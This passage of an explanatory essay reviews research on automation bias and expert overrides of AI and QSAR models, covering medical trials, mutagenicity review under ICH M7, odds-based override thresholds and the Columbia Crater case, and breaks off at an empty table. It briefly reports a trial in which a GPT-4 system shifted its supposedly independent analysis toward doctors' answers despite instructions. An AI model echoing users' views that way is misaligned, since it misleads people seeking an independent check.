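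A run of correct answers builds trust that a later error can exploit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. The suggested grades, supposedly from a new AI product, were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, showed nine readers brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there:

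| Experience of the reader | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called clear, no AI | Brain scans called clear, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced mammogram readers lost nearly half their accuracy. Suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time are unusually bad, so the radiologists' error rate would be lower in practice.

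### When following the model is justified

A toxicologist who follows a model more accurate than she is may be acting sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a definition of appropriate reliance based on whether people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, rather than on how often they agree with the model.

There are four possible outcomes, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts separately: a person can follow right advice, override wrong advice, follow wrong advice or override right advice. Suppose a model classifies 100 impurities as harmless or suspect and gets 90 right. Three toxicologists use it in different ways:

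| How she uses the model | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it every time | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |
| Overrides when she has evidence | 87 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 93 |
| Overrides half the time, at random | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50 |

The first toxicologist does nearly as well as the second but adds nothing beyond the model's advice. The third follows wrong advice much less often than the first, so she would look like an improvement in a report that measured only that.

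Following wrong advice counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, such as a positive Ames test that the toxicologist could have found in a two-minute search; otherwise the mistake was bad luck. Checking less can also be reasonable. At an hour per item, checking all 285 items would take the reactor reviewer about 95 hours for each failure she found. That is too long to spend finding missing page numbers, but it may be worthwhile for a fault in the shutdown system.

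### Doctors given faulty advice

In the best-known trial on this question, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases. Stein reports that accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. If another tool's right and wrong answers had the same effects, it would need to be right about 80% of the time before the gains outweighed the losses (11.3 ÷ (11.3 + 2.9), using the lower gain).

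That trial used an image classifier. A more recent one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested a language model in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in how such models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

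Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some faulty ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was voluntary and that about 70% of participants did so.

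A 2025 study of 28 physicians, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Current models make fewer errors than ChatGPT-4o, so doctors would see bad advice less often. However, they probably would not catch a larger share of it, because rarer errors give them less reason to check.

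### Good advice left unused

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

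This fits older research on advice from other people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two would be more accurate. A toxicologist who estimates 30% and then sees a model's 12% would settle on 24% rather than the average of 21%.

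The same expert can therefore trust a model too much on one case and too little on the next, and a general warning to be sceptical does not help her tell these cases apart. Suppose she is using the model that is right on 90 impurities out of 100, and a warning makes her override ten more of its decisions at random. On average she corrects one error and introduces nine, so she ends up with eight fewer correct decisions. The warning is useful only if it leads her to check evidence that distinguishes the model's errors from its correct decisions.

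### Slow review of documents

None of these experiments involved anyone reading a safety case for months. Stein had to argue from medicine, aviation and air defence because there was little direct evidence from nuclear review, and the effect sizes above cannot be carried over to it. A reviewer with twelve weeks has time to trace a finding to its source, which a doctor with twelve minutes per case has little chance to do.

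In his account, reviewers defer out of habit rather than time pressure, so a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage once its users have stopped checking. A trial at launch, when everyone is curious and careful, would then be a poor guide to how people review two years later. Written reasons, normally a strength of slow review, lose their value if the reviewer copies them from the AI's output.

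Organisations can also teach deference. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that blamed training and culture more than the individual crews, because the training had put too little emphasis on verifying the system's classifications. A regulator could teach the same deference more slowly by praising reviewers for speed and questioning only those who disagree with the tool.

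Nuclear regulators already require plant designers to justify what they automate and to show that operators can take over when the automation fails. Stein proposes that regulators apply the same discipline to their own reviews.

### Writing down a judgement first

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have experts write down their own judgement before they see the model's. Stein recommends this for findings that matter to safety, but not for every use of AI, because it requires a second analysis.

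A direct test found no clear benefit from having doctors form their own analysis before seeing the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 US doctors to see the analysis of a customised GPT-4 system either before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% using conventional resources only. The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

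However, the advice contained no planted errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. Starting from a good answer does little harm. The trial therefore gives some idea of what is lost by judging independently when the model is right, but doesn't show how much this helps when the model is wrong. The written judgement is also useful because without it nobody can tell afterwards whether an assessor agreed with the model or copied it.

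The trial also found that when doctors went first and pasted their answers into the system along with the case, the AI's supposedly independent analysis shifted towards those answers, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A toxicologist who has written "probably harmless" should therefore withhold that note from the model until it has answered, because its agreement would otherwise be very little evidence that the toxicologist is right.

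The extra time in the trial was only about a minute on cases that took ten or eleven minutes, but duplicating a full safety assessment could take weeks.

### Forcing the expert to consider alternatives

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that interrupt automatic acceptance, such as making people say why a recommendation might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants found the most effective steps the most frustrating, so a busy department may drop them or complete them without thinking.

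Forcing steps can also fail outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Having the model supply the alternatives is not an easy substitute. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study in radiology, found no significant gain from a list of possible diagnoses.

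Asking reviewers a specific question probably works better than asking a general one, though nobody has tested this in toxicology. A reviewer can answer "Could the model be wrong?" with a yes and look no further. In the case that Amberg and colleagues described, asking "What does this impurity turn into in water?" would have led a reviewer to the hydrazoic acid.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

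Explanations are meant to help experts spot bad reasoning, but they may not prevent deference to the model. In the *JAMA* trial, biased AI cut accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations can also increase deference. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, participants followed wrong suggestions more often when written reasoning came with them. Highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect.

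Whether an explanation keeps experts from deferring to the model seems to depend largely on how hard it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Checking a paragraph on why an impurity "lacks the features of known mutagens" takes as long as assessing the impurity itself, whereas an expert can check the statement "Its closest tested relative was negative in all five strains" in two minutes if the test report is attached.

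Noticing flaws in an explanation can help people avoid relying on a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Editing the contradictions out of a draft before an expert reads it would remove that clue.

Displays of uncertainty have a similar record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some received advice that only implied the answer. Each change reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the advice badly.

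A display may help an assessor more if it points to a particular weakness than if it gives only a general rating such as "confidence: moderate". Stein suggests showing assumptions, and how close a result is to the limit, as prominently as the result itself. An engineer who reads "Passes, but fails if the soil is softer than 300 m/s" knows what to measure.

### Warnings and training on failures

Faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training, so a course of that length is not enough to prevent this. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether they would have done even worse without the training.

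Warnings have had some success. In the 2026 experiment *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. The paper concludes that warnings made people less likely to absorb the AI's bias. But noticing that errors exist is easier than identifying them, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

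Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Aviation has done the most to train people this way. Stein reports that training reduces automation bias more when instructors make the automation fail during practice than when they only warn that it can, though it does not eliminate the bias. He also describes pilots who said they would never shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Asking experts what they would do is therefore a poor test of the training.

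A company can build such practice from its own history. It might take 40 past impurities with known Ames results, ten of which the model got wrong, and have the toxicologist decide on each before she learns the answer. The 30 correct predictions are as necessary as the ten errors, because if the model is wrong in every practice case, she learns to override everything. In the earlier example, doing that would have eliminated most of her accuracy.

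### Personal accountability

Putting an expert's name on a decision takes little effort, and it helps under some conditions. Stein cites experiments from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Having to comply with a procedure did not give the same protection. Asking the toxicologist what she checked, what she found and why she agrees makes her answer for her judgement, whereas a form with the line "AI output reviewed: yes/no" only requires her to comply.

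Adding more signatures may weaken the effect. In the same line of research, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation failed to flag. It is better to give each reviewer of a safety chapter a named part, so one person answers for the heat calculation and another for the soil.

Raising the stakes has a limited effect on deference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that participants paid for accuracy consulted the AI less, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers. But access to AI suppressed "I don't know" just as strongly as it did without payment. Heavier personal liability could also make a toxicologist follow the model more closely, if she expects more blame for an error in her own judgement than for one made by following approved software. An organisation that wants independent judgement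 has to treat a well-reasoned disagreement as good work even when the model turns out to be right.

### Practice without the AI

Bainbridge's worry about fading skills was a prediction based on control rooms. The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out such growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

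All the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. Bowel examinations also depend on quick visual attention, which may fade faster than knowledge of toxicology.

People can also pick up a tool's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who classified images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kinds of errors as the AI after the help stopped. A toxicologist who has used a model for years may therefore repeat its errors when assessing a case without it, and then mistake the agreement between the two assessments for confirmation.

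Regular work without AI is the natural way to counter skill loss, and Stein recommends it for selected review tasks. There is still no evidence that it preserves skill in this kind of work, or of how much practice is enough. It also requires the old tools, data and procedures to remain available, which a company can easily forget when it cancels a software licence.

### Setting up a review

The reactor reviewer can combine several of these measures without assessing all 300 requirements by hand, which would take her 300 hours.

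1. *Choose items for independent review before running the tool.* She picks 30 for which a missed failure would be most dangerous or the tool has little experience.
2. *Assess them and write down the findings.* The note gives a conclusion, the main reason and one fact that would change her mind. It stays out of the tool's reach.
3. *Compare the two sets of findings.* She settles each disagreement from the source documents, and does not give way because the tool is usually right.
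4. *Check the tool's 15 flags.* For each one, she also looks for a related problem that the tool did not name.
5. *Sample the silence.* A colleague with named responsibility checks 20 random items that the tool passed.
6. *Rotate the choice.* Ten of the 30 items change from one application to the next, so that she also keeps in practice on ordinary ones.

This takes about 65 hours, and the 30 independent assessments also give her practice working without the AI. If two of the three missed failures are among her 30 items and she finds 80% of failures when working alone, she has a 96% chance of catching at least one of the two. If she had spent the same 30 hours on items drawn at random from the 285 that the tool passed, her chance of catching any of the three would have been 23%.

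The advantage depends on choosing the right items. If the tool's misses are unrelated to danger or novelty, her 30 items will contain few of them. Occasional planted errors can show whether she and her colleague are still checking. If the colleague's random sample keeps finding failures in one part of the application, such as the cooling system, she should choose more of her 30 items from that part next time.

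## Deciding when to override the model

A reviewer who writes down her own judgement first will sometimes disagree with the model and then has to decide which answer should stand. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* notes that, in impurity review, the ICH guideline lets an expert overturn any prediction but sets out no strategy for doing so.

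### Five grounds for an override

The simplest reason to override a model is a wrong input. A QSAR model works from a drawing of the molecule, and Kruhlak (2022) warned in *Improving (Q)SAR Review with Structure-Data Files (SD Files)* that a wrong drawing makes the prediction invalid. One extra carbon atom, or a group attached at a different position, can change the result. Kruhlak was scientific lead of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) team that checks such predictions. Its staff sometimes had to redraw molecules from poor images, which can introduce new errors. A toxicologist should therefore first compare the drawing in the software's report with the chemist's own. If they differ, she can correct the drawing and run the model again.

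Reviewers can also set a prediction aside when the case falls outside the model's applicability domain, even if the software raises no warning. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes a chemical with a group of atoms that can release formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. The rule-based model flagged the group. The statistical model predicted that the chemical was harmless, with a confidence score that normally corresponds to about 75% accuracy. But none of its training chemicals contained that group, so its prediction was based on the rest of the molecule. The reviewers overrode the negative prediction, and the Ames test was positive.

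Meehl's broken leg is the classic case of a decisive fact the model lacked. In another of Foster and colleagues' examples, the rule-based model flagged a chemical because the body can convert it into an amine, and many amines of that type damage DNA. The reviewers found that two close relatives of this amine had tested negative in several strains of bacteria. They cleared the chemical, and its own Ames test was negative.

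To count as a broken leg, a fact has to be true, absent from the model's calculation and strong enough to change the answer. The two relatives met these conditions for the rule-based model. But the statistical model had already been trained on them, so a reviewer who cited the relatives and that model's negative prediction as separate reasons would have counted some of the same evidence twice. Experts may treat too many facts as broken legs, so it helps to ask whether a fact would have seemed as important if it had pointed the other way.

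Sometimes a prediction conflicts with a known mechanism. Amberg and colleagues describe a large impurity containing an epoxide, a small ring of atoms that often reacts with DNA. The statistical model gave an unclear result, mainly because it had been trained on chemicals with exposed epoxides. In the impurity, bulky neighbouring groups hindered access to the ring, so a reviewer could reasonably discount the signal. Chemistry can also give reviewers reason to doubt a reassuring result. Foster and colleagues reviewed a reagent that chemists use because it readily transfers a fluorine atom to other molecules. The rule-based model found no alert, and the statistical model could not classify it. The reviewers treated it as a suspected mutagen because of its reactivity, and the Ames test was positive.

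The last reason to override a model is that its prediction does not account for some consequence of the decision. Both models predict an Ames result, which does not reflect how potent the chemical is or who will take it. ICH identifies three groups of chemicals, including N-nitroso compounds, that may carry a significant cancer risk even below 1.5 micrograms a day, so accepting a "positive" and applying the usual limit could be too lenient. Conversely, the ICH guideline does not apply to drugs for advanced cancer. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also confirms that a mutagen counts as harmless if well-conducted animal studies show that it does not cause cancer, so an expert can override the model even when its Ames prediction is correct.

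These grounds affect the decision differently. A wrong input or an unfamiliar structure gives the expert reason to disregard the prediction and rely on what else she knows. A decisive fact or a mechanism is evidence for a different answer. The consequences of an error affect how sure she has to be before overriding the model.

### Unease, seniority and memorable cases

*Bridging science and curriculum* (Hall and Johnson, 2026) recommends expert review but calls it "inherently subjective". The danger is that reviewers mistake a feeling about a case for knowledge of it.

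Unease can be the first sign of real knowledge, so it is a good reason to look further. The toxicologist should try to name the group of atoms, the study or the test condition that bothers her. If she has looked for an hour and still can't name anything, she has no grounds to override the model.

Seniority has the same weakness. A head of department may well know more chemistry than the reviewer, but in that case he can say what the model has missed. If he can only cite his thirty years of experience, he has told the reviewer nothing about the impurity.

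A toxicologist may remember an impurity that they cleared on two negative predictions and that later proved to be a mutagen. That one case is no evidence that the models are worse than their record, because someone who has signed off 100 such impurities should expect about eight of these mistakes. The case is relevant if the old chemical had the same reactive group as the new one, because its test result then comes from a closely related chemical.

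### What to do with each pair of results

Lhasa Limited, which makes one of the most widely used pairs of models, shows the usual route through the guideline in its *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023). The table combines that route with the results for the 15,886 chemicals that Amberg and colleagues collected, leaving out a few rarer combinations. "Indeterminate" means the chemical is inside the model's domain but the evidence conflicts.

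| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Mutagens | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% | Test, or treat as a suspected mutagen |
| Indeterminate | Positive | 516 | 50.6% | The same, unless a review refutes the positive |
| Negative | Positive | 499 | 37.5% | The same, unless a review refutes the positive |
| Outside domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% | The same, unless a review refutes the positive |
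| Positive | Negative | 353 | 24.7% | The same, unless a review refutes the positive |
| Indeterminate | Negative | 668 | 23.2% | Find out why the result is unclear |
| Outside domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% | Find more evidence, or test |
| Outside domain | Outside domain | 1,558 | 11.8% | Find more evidence, or test |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% | Sign off, at up to 1 milligram a day |

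When the models disagree, a positive from the rule-based model is the more serious warning (37.5% against 24.7%). A reviewer who treats all disagreements alike ignores this difference.

Chemicals that were out of domain for both models were less likely to be mutagens than the average chemical in the collection (11.8% against 17.25%). The EMA's explanation is that chemists understand well which structures react with DNA, so a dangerous one is unlikely to fall outside the models' domains. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of these chemicals are related to new drugs and lack reactive features. An out-of-domain result therefore means that evidence is missing, and isn't in itself a sign of danger.

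The EMA still requires further work before anyone clears such an impurity. The reviewer can compare it with tested relatives, examine whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another model of the same type. Chemists often attach a protecting group to block a reactive part of a molecule during manufacture, and a model may have no data on the combination. For these cases, Amberg and colleagues suggest the simple fix of running the model on the molecule without the group and using that prediction in the review.

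Companies have tended to test only the impurities that looked suspicious, so these percentages are just a starting point. A company that has its own records should prefer them to these percentages.

### How often FDA experts changed the prediction

Two sets of FDA reviews show how experts have used this freedom. Amberg and colleagues report the first, of 519 impurities between May 2016 and April 2017. Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential* summarises a later study of 1,002 impurities:

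| Models' combined result | 519 impurities | 1,002 impurities |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4.2% changed to negative | 24% downgraded |
| Negative | 2.1% changed to positive | 4.6% upgraded |
| Unclear | 61% changed to negative, 11% to positive | 91% resolved |
| All results | 13% changed | 26% changed |

In both sets, the experts mostly settled unclear results, and they downgraded positives more readily than they upgraded negatives. One would expect this from a system that produces many false alarms because it treats any single positive result as a positive overall. The two sets differ too much on positives (4.2% against 24%) for either figure to be taken as normal. The reviewers may have combined the models' results in different ways.

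In the larger study, the experts most often changed a result because the suspicious group had different chemical surroundings in the training chemicals, or because those chemicals contained other reactive groups. Foster and colleagues give an example of the second reason, in which the statistical model predicted with only 7% confidence that a chemical would test positive. The mutagens behind the prediction contained amine or nitro groups that the chemical lacked, and its closest relative had tested negative in five strains. The reviewers judged the chemical non-mutagenic, and its Ames test was negative.

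But an overturn rate doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 100 impurities each have at least one positive prediction, and neither model is undecided or out of its domain. At the rate found in Amberg and colleagues' collection, about 49 of them would be mutagens. An expert who downgraded 24 at random would clear about 12 mutagens, while a very good expert who downgraded the same number might clear one or two. Both would have an overturn rate of 24%. To tell them apart, somebody has to test the chemicals they cleared, and the larger FDA study compared only 36 chemicals with known Ames results.

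### A small test with known answers

The workshop behind Foster and colleagues' examples, held in 2019, did have known answers. The organisers circulated 20 chemicals that they expected to confuse the models, and Foster and colleagues, who work for Lhasa, reviewed them with the company's software. They left three out of the scoring because the Ames test may not suit chemicals of that type. The other 17 comprised eight mutagens and nine harmless chemicals:

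| | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Statistical model | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Both models, any positive counts | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| After expert review | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Expert review halved the number of false alarms, from six to three. It had a smaller effect on missed mutagens, which fell from three of the eight to two.

Getting 11 of 17 chemicals right is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 38% to 86% on chemicals like these, and Foster and colleagues advise caution. The result also applies only to hard cases. They report that on ordinary chemicals the two models agree 70 to 85% of the time and can be up to 90% accurate when they do. An expert reviewing those chemicals has far fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

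### Justifications that the FDA finds weak

A common argument for clearing a flagged impurity is that the drug itself, or a close chemical relative, contains the same suspicious group and has tested negative. FDA scientists looked at 109 cases sent to their specialist team, and 14 involved this argument. The FDA's *Protecting Public Health Using Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships and Expert Knowledge*, a 2024 poster that gives its authors' views and not official policy, lists the usual faults:

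- The impurity and the comparison compound were not similar enough.
- The comparison compound had itself tested positive.
- The comparison compound had weak test data, or none.

The lack of similarity can be hard to see. In one of the poster's examples, an impurity and a drug both contained an aromatic amine, a group that the body can turn into a compound that reacts with DNA. The drug had tested negative, but possibly because a bulky neighbouring group shielded its amine and prevented that conversion, and the amine in the impurity was exposed.

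To make the argument properly, the toxicologist needs a comparison compound that has the same group in the same surroundings and was negative in an Ames test using five strains, with and without liver enzymes. If the impurity has a second suspicious group that the comparison compound lacks, she has to deal with that group separately.

Another fault is using a model to answer a question it wasn't designed for. *Successful Practices for Pharmacology/Toxicology Justification in ANDAs* (Dancy, 2024), a talk by an FDA reviewer of generic drugs, lists predictions of general toxicity among the common deficiencies because nobody has validated them for judging impurities. A negative prediction for mutagenicity is not evidence that a chemical is safe for the liver.

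### Changes in 2026

The ICH guideline calls for expert review only where it is warranted. The UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (February 2026) goes further, recommending a thorough review of all predictions, including those on which the models agree. Such review would also keep toxicologists in practice on ordinary molecules.

The committee also warned against using an extra model as a tiebreaker without reviewing its output. Two models may predict a positive for the same wrong reason, for instance because both learned from similar chemicals with a reactive group that the impurity lacks. A two-to-one vote then counts the same error twice. The committee is less careful when it defends expert review by citing how often experts overturn unclear and out-of-domain results (over 90% and 75%), since those figures do not measure how often the experts were right.

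For impurities that do not cause mutations, EMA's *Reflection paper on the qualification of non-mutagenic impurities* (2026) recommends using existing data, computer models and laboratory methods, with expert opinion, before any new animal study. Dancy's talk suggests that the FDA was more sceptical of computer models for this purpose in 2024, so a justification that persuades one regulator may not persuade another. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that ICH is considering an addendum on N-nitrosamines, so more change is likely.

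### How strong the evidence has to be

Now suppose both models predict that the impurity in the tablet is a mutagen, and the toxicologist thinks they are wrong. About 60% of such chemicals are mutagens, so the odds that the impurity is a mutagen are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Her company has decided that missing a mutagen is ten times as bad as running a needless test, so she should accept "harmless" only if those odds are below 1 to 10, or 0.1.

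New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds ÷ (how many times likelier the evidence is if the chemical is harmless)

To lower the odds from 1.5 to 0.1, her evidence has to be at least 15 times more likely if the chemical is harmless than if it is a mutagen.

She has a negative Ames test on a close relative. In her company's past cases, the closest relative tested negative for 90% of the harmless impurities and for 15% of the mutagens. Her evidence is therefore six times likelier if the impurity is harmless (90 ÷ 15), and the odds fall to 0.25, which is a 20% risk. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, counted in needless tests:

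| Strength of the evidence | Odds | Risk that it is a mutagen | Cost of signing off | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 60% | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 times | 0.25 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 15 times | 0.10 | 9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 times | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 |

She is probably right that the impurity is harmless, but she should still order the test. This can frustrate an expert, because being 80% sure feels like enough to overrule software.

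She could look for a second piece of evidence. If it were 2.5 times as likely for a harmless chemical as for a harmful one, and unrelated to the first, the two together would reach 15. A test of another related chemical with the same structure, by the same laboratory, would add much less, because anything that made the first result misleading could also affect the second.

The same relative would justify an override if only the statistical model had predicted a positive, because the odds would have started at 0.33 and fallen to 0.055, a risk of about 5%. The relative would also be enough if the company thought a missed mutagen only three times as bad as a needless test, because the threshold would then be 0.33. Two toxicologists who seem to disagree about chemistry may actually be disagreeing about how much worse a missed mutagen is than a needless test.

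It takes much less evidence to doubt a reassuring result. After two negative results, the odds that the compound is a mutagen are about 0.09, just under the threshold for testing. Evidence only 1.14 times as likely for a mutagen as for a non-mutagen is therefore enough to justify a test. The guideline's default of signing off on two negatives makes sense only if a missed mutagen is no worse than about eleven needless tests.

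Doubting the models doesn't show that the impurity is harmless. Suppose the toxicologist discovers that both models used a wrong drawing and she can't rerun them. She would have to discard their two positive results and return to the base rate of 17.25%, or odds of 0.21. That is still twice the threshold, so she would order a test anyway.

### Testing, delaying, narrowing and escalating

When the evidence falls short, the toxicologist doesn't have to choose between the model's answer and her own.

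She can run an Ames test, whose result overrules the predictions and so usually settles the disagreement. Chemists may first have to make enough of the impurity, which takes time and money. The wrong solvent can also produce a misleading positive result. Foster and colleagues excluded their three chemicals because such compounds react with DMSO, a common laboratory solvent, to form a substance that does cause mutations.

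A test is also a waste if no likely result would change the decision. The EMA's reflection paper cites a survey of animal studies on 467 impurities, and none of the studies identified a toxic impurity. In nearly all the studies, the animals received the impurity at a low level within the drug, so any harm it did would have been hard to detect or to separate from the drug's own effects.

She can delay if she is waiting for something specific, such as a test result for a related chemical. Waiting for better software is seldom worthwhile. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues (2020), in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, ran successive versions of six models on 3,367 chemicals. Over four to eight years of updates, fewer than 5% of each model's predictions changed from negative to positive. The EMA recommends rerunning the models before the first application to market the drug,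 and earlier if new data cast doubt on a prediction.

She could support a six-month clinical trial while the laboratory runs the Ames test, and leave the decision on lifelong use until the result is in. ICH sets higher limits for shorter treatments, and the limit for a suspected mutagen taken for between one and twelve months is 20 micrograms a day, exactly the amount in the tablet. For some impurities, chemists can avoid the question by showing that later manufacturing steps remove nearly all of the chemical. A calculation can be enough if it predicts that less than 1% of the lifelong limit, or 0.015 micrograms a day, will remain, but the tablet contains far more than that.

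Finally, she can escalate, which helps if the next person has different knowledge or better data. FDA reviewers send questionable predictions and poorly documented analyses to Kruhlak's former team. In 2016 they made 217 such requests, covering 473 chemicals. The specialists may search for data again and run their own models, so they can add evidence as well as authority.

Drug companies have used most of these options. Amberg and colleagues cite an analysis of out-of-domain impurities in new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017. Companies resolved 70% of them with expert knowledge, 21% with testing or tighter control, and 6% with an additional model. The remaining 3% had no follow-up.

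### A procedure for the decision

1. Check the input and the software version, and run the models again if either is wrong.
2. Write the ground for the override in one sentence, with a source that somebody else can look up.
3. Find the odds for this pair of predictions, from the company's own cases if there are enough.
4. Use a cost ratio that somebody set before the case arose. A reviewer who chooses it afterwards can justify either answer.
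5. Estimate how often the new evidence turns up for harmless chemicals and for mutagens. If the estimate is a guess, use the less favourable end of the range.
6. Override if the result crosses the threshold. Otherwise test, delay, narrow or escalate.

### Columbia and the Crater model

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the wing could survive the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes how they made that judgment.

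The engineers used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's protective tiles. Crater's developers had fitted it to tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, slightly larger than a golf ball. The engineers estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches (20 litres), 400 times as large. In some scenarios, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath them.

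The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. In the earlier tests, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so they regarded it as conservative. The model also ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which would resist penetration. They concluded that the real damage would be less severe and that the shuttle could return safely. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

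Both reasons had some basis. The dense layer was real, and it is fair to challenge a formula that leaves out a known mechanism. But the engineers had no test showing how much the layer would protect against a piece of foam that size. They also rejected Crater's prediction of a hole as unreliable, while relying on its record of overestimating damage to argue that the hole would be smaller. That record came entirely from small pieces, so they could not tell from it whether the formula would overestimate or underestimate the damage from a large one.

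The accident doesn't prove that Crater was right, either. Crater modelled damage to tiles, but the fatal breach was in a reinforced carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The engineers' conclusion about the tiles might have been correct. For the carbon panels, they used a similar formula based on ice impacts, and again relied on judgement to extend it to foam.

They mistakenly treated doubt about the warning as evidence of safety. Without Crater, they had no reliable estimate of the damage, and with seven lives at stake, even a modest risk justified a closer look. Engineers asked three times for photographs of the wing in orbit, which would have served the same purpose as an Ames test for an impurity, but the shuttle's managers did not obtain any. If Crater had predicted only a shallow dent, the size of the foam would have been an equally good reason to distrust it, and the engineers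 would still have needed the photographs.

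## Recording overrides and measuring whether they help

To find out whether an expert's overrides generally help, an organisation has to record many of them as they happen, learn how the cases turned out, and compare the results with what following the model would have produced. A single accident or good catch is too little evidence to judge by.

### What to write down

Suppose the statistical model flags an impurity, the rule-based model does not, and the toxicologist clears it. Her record might look like this:

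| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
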